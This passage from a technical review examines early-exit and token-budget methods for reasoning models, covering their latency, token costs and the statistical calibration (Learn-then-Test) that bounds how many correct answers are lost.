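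The judge's scores are another source of uncertainty. The judge saw reference information with each question, so it may have filled gaps in a derivation itself. Min and colleagues, by contrast, told their judge to ignore outside knowledge and not to supply missing steps. The audit's judge also rated the trace before the exit, so its scores may not fully credit work the model showed later in its answer. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how well the scores agree with human ratings.

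Full reasoning sometimes fails this test too. Among its outputs that scored below 50, the judge cited an insufficient derivation in 36% and a contradiction between the trace and the answer in 49%. For DEER, the shares were 39% and 54%. A better stopping rule could not fix these flaws in the full traces.

When the trace gives a weaker justification, a reader who uses it to check the answer must work out the missing steps or take the result on trust. This matters less for programming, where the user can run tests. DEER's two largest losses were on TruthfulQA, where a reader may find a wrong answer plausible and have no quick way to test it. Even a complete trace is a limited check, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

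## Token cost, latency and limits on lost correct answers

The access to the model that an operator needs to run these methods in a service depends on the method. Blocking words requires changing the logits, and NEAT and steering require the internal activations, so for these the operator normally has to host the model. Rules based on trial answers require the unfinished trace and a way to resume it, and usually token probabilities as well. A token limit requires only software that enforces it. Most methods also have a threshold, which the operator needs sample questions to set. If the answers to those questions are known, the operator can also check how many correct answers the method loses.

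### Controls in current software

NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, part of the documentation for its model-serving software, describes a `reasoning_budget` field that sets a hard limit on thinking tokens, much like budget forcing. Some models also accept a `low_effort` setting, which encourages shorter reasoning but doesn't limit its length. Support varies by version, and for version 1.12 NVIDIA lists only one model that can use the hard limit.

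The open-source server vLLM returns the reasoning trace in a separate field for many model families, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 4, according to vLLM's *reasoning outputs*. A thread on its forum, *Deployment example for a qwen3 model with hybrid thinking*, describes a `thinking_token_budget` parameter for Qwen3 models and a switch that turns thinking off. Operators should check that such settings take effect. In another thread, a user extracting data from document images with Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM 0.18.0 reported that the model sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning, and that the parameter meant to prevent this did nothing.

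Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* describes a single `thinking_budget` field that works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and AWS Bedrock, although the accepted values differ by provider. The response does not show the reasoning by default, so users of these services cannot apply most stopping rules that read the trace and are largely limited to budgets and effort settings.

### Why time and tokens can diverge

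A model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. To generate one token, the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on fast serving, explains that this loading limits the speed when there are few simultaneous requests. When the text already exists, the GPU can process many of its tokens in one pass.

The server also avoids repeating work by storing a key vector and a value vector for each token at every attention layer. With this KV cache, it can generate a trial answer from the stored trace, then resume the trace from the same point. Without the cache, it has to process the question and the trace again before each trial answer, and again before resuming.

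A server generates tokens for many users together in a batch, so each loading of the weights serves all of them. But a larger batch has more cached keys and values to read, which slows token generation for every user. A trial answer therefore adds little time on a lightly loaded GPU and may add more on a busy one.

*RKSC* (2026), which shares cached computation among several reasoning branches, splits the total time into four parts:

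$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha n^2 + B\beta n + Bt\gamma + \delta$$

Here $n$ is the length of the shared prompt, $B$ the number of branches and $t$ the number of tokens generated in each. The four terms cover processing the prompt, starting the branches, generating tokens and a final verification. Early exit reduces only $t$. If a response takes 20 seconds and the other terms account for 2 of them, halving the generated tokens saves 9 seconds, or 45%, not counting any delay from trial answers.

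### Running trial answers in parallel

In April 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed hiding the delay from DEER's trial answers by generating them in parallel with the reasoning. At a reflection word, the software starts two branches from the same cache, one that continues the reasoning and one that writes the trial answer. An attention mask stops each branch from attending to the other, and every step produces a token for both. If the trial answer fails DEER's confidence test, the software deletes the trial answer's part of the cache and the reasoning continues without a pause.

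This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of generated tokens, and some reasoning tokens are wasted whenever the trace ends. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) notes that it also takes extra memory. According to the conference poster by Yang and colleagues, parallel DEER's speed improved more than proportionally as the output got shorter. This may be because later tokens have a larger cache to read, so cutting the end of a trace avoids generating the slowest tokens.

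### Measured response times

Published timings of DEER conflict. In its developers' tests with Hugging Face's transformers library, it reduced latency by 27.9–40.1% on MATH-500 and AMC 2023. But Min and colleagues found it slower than full reasoning on the distilled Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, even though its token counts, including trial answers, were 21.5% and 11.9% lower. Dynasor was faster than full reasoning on the smaller model and much slower on the larger one. The parallel version of DEER may account for part of the conflict, since a copy of DEER's GitHub repository lists that version as "Coming Soon".

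Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, found that running time closely tracked the number of tokens generated. They compared a fixed token limit with a learned stopping rule, a small classifier that reads trial answers at up to 14 checkpoints. They timed Qwen3-8B on 167 questions from each of two test sets, using vLLM on one GPU with 16 requests at a time. The table gives mean times relative to full reasoning.

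| Method | MATH-500: mean | Median | 90th percentile | MMLU-Pro: mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 1.00 | 40 s | 119 s | 1.00 | 31 s | 139 s |
| Fixed limit | 0.93 | 41 s | 117 s | 0.60 | 32 s | 48 s |
| Learned rule | 0.80 | 31 s | 86 s | 0.65 | 21 s | 63 s |

Every method kept the time per generated token within 2% of that of full reasoning. Mean response time does not show which responses got faster. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed limit cut the time for the slowest responses by about two-thirds but left the median unchanged, while the learned rule also made typical responses faster.

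Turning off the cache raised the learned rule's time per token on MATH-500 to only 1.04 times that of full reasoning, so reprocessing the trace probably does not explain why Min and colleagues found DEER slow. The number of interruptions may matter more. The learned rule generated 8 to 10 trial answers per question, whereas DEER can check at dozens of reflection words, and each check may require a separate server call.

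### What a trial answer costs

Even when reprocessing is fast, a provider may charge for it. Let $p$ be the price of an input token relative to an output token. If a rule draws trial answers after $B_0, \ldots, B_j$ reasoning tokens and stops at the last, Dong and colleagues calculate its cost as

$$c = B_j + \sum_{k \le j}\ell_k + p\Bigl[\sum_{k\le j}(P+B_k) + \sum_{k<j}(P+B_k)\Bigr]$$

where $P$ is the length of the prompt and $\ell_k$ the length of each trial answer. The bracket counts the text that the operator sends again, first for the trial answers and then to resume the trace.

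In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B reasons for 1,060 tokens to work out someone's age. The correct answer is 109, and the trial answers after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens are 99, 99, 112, 119, 109 and 109. The table compares the costs, in output tokens, assuming a 60-token prompt.

| Method | Free reuse of the cache ($p=0$) | Discounted cached input ($p=0.025$) | Full-price input ($p=0.25$) |
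|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 1,065 | 1,065 | 1,065 |
| Six trial answers, stop at 768 | 796 | 896 | 1,793 |
| Fixed limit of 512 | 517 | 531 | 660 |

At full price, the rule with six trial answers costs 68% more than letting the model finish. A fixed limit is cheap because it needs only one trial answer, but a limit of 256 tokens would have returned the wrong answer, 112.

### Testing a limit with Learn-then-Test

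Dong and colleagues mainly study how to bound the harm from early exit. They count a question as lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and early exit does not, and define the risk as the share of all questions lost. Accuracy can't fall by more than this, and usually falls by less because stopping early also corrects some wrong answers. A 5% limit on the risk allows a larger share of correct answers to be lost, especially on hard tests. Qwen3-8B gets 61% of GPQA Diamond right with full reasoning, so losing 5% of the questions would mean losing about 8% of its correct answers.

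To find a safe setting, they use Learn-then-Test, a general statistical procedure. The operator takes $n$ calibration questions with known answers and counts how many a candidate setting loses, $k$. The test then asks how likely so few losses would be if the true risk were exactly at the target $\alpha$:

$$\text{p-value} = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The setting passes if this probability is at most 5%. Suppose an operator has 200 calibration questions, sets a 5% risk target and tests token limits from the longest to the shortest:

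| Token limit | Questions lost | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1 | 0.0004 | Pass |
| 6,144 | 2 | 0.002 | Pass |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.026 | Pass |
| 3,072 | 7 | 0.21 | Fail |
| 2,048 | 15 | | Not tested |

The operator deploys the lowest limit that passed, 4,096 tokens. The 3,072-token limit lost correct answers on 3.5% of the sample, but it failed because a limit with a true risk of 5% would lose that few or fewer 21% of the time.

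Because testing stops at the first failure, an unsafe limit can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes by luck. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many limits are in the sequence. If the operator also tests a learned rule on the same questions, each sequence gets half of this allowance, 2.5%. The 4,096-token limit would then narrowly fail.

A setting that loses no correct answers still needs at least 59 calibration questions to pass at a 5% target, or 72 when two sequences share the allowance. The guarantee assumes that later questions resemble the calibration questions, and it applies on average rather than to any particular answer.

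### A fixed limit against a learned rule

Dong and colleagues first released their study in June 2026, and the results here come from the November revision. They tested two Qwen3 models and two distilled DeepSeek models on GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice word problems. They ran 15 of the 20 possible pairings of model and dataset. For each pairing, they averaged the results over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets.

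The learned rule isn't strictly training-free, because its classifier trains on up to 500 questions with known answers. The classifier uses eight features, including the confidence of the trial answer, its agreement with earlier trial answers and the frequency of reflection words. Both methods return the trial answer itself, which ends at the first line break. This prevents the model from resuming its reasoning after the exit, but the user gets no explanation.

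The table gives some of the results at a 5% risk target, with free reuse of the cache.

| Test set and model | Saved by fixed limit | Saved by learned rule | Accuracy, full → learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 45.7% | 96.0 → 93.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8 → 93.9 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 92.2 → 89.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3% | 28.7% | 93.8 → 91.4 |
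| MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.9% | 18.8% | 88.5 → 86.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 26.0% | 75.7 → 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3 → 79.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0 → 62.3 |

On free-form mathematics with Qwen3, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than the fixed limit, with accuracy 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed limit saved more with all four models. But small differences are unreliable. When the researchers sampled new traces for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the learned rule saved more in one of three runs.

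The fixed limit does well on MMLU-Pro partly because risk counts only lost correct answers. Cutting the trace of a question that full reasoning gets wrong therefore adds no risk, and such questions make up 18–41% of MMLU-Pro, depending on the model. GPQA Diamond also has many of them, but a safe fixed limit there has to be long, because for a tenth of the questions that the Qwen3 models get right, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens.

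Simple training-free signals did worse than either method. Dong and colleagues tested stopping rules based on confidence, entropy, a jump in confidence, and agreement between answers. Choosing among the four saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer it would later correct, so these rules need very strict thresholds to stay within 5%. The tests used simplified rules on a common schedule, so they don't show how DEER or Dynasor would rank. They suggest that a well-chosen token limit would also achieve some of the savings reported against full reasoning.

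The better method also depends on the risk target and token prices. In 8 of the 15 combinations, it changed at least once as the risk target rose from 5% to 20%. When input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, the fixed limit beat the 14-checkpoint rule in every case. Using calibration questions to choose between the two gave a saving within 4 points of the better method's, except on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where only 99 calibration questions were available and the saving fell 11.6 points short.

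### Moving to another task

Dong and colleagues also applied settings calibrated on one test set to a different one, for 44 pairs of test sets. The fixed limit and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% target in 18 pairs. With either method, settings from GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B's traces are short, lost correct answers on more than a fifth of the MATH-500 questions. Settings from test sets with long traces were usually safe on those with short traces, but saved much less than they could have.

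Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs. The learned rule could keep its old classifier, although retraining the classifier saved more tokens. It is hard for an operator to notice that the questions have changed, because a model stopped early doesn't produce the answer it would otherwise have reached. To measure how many correct answers are lost, the operator has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.
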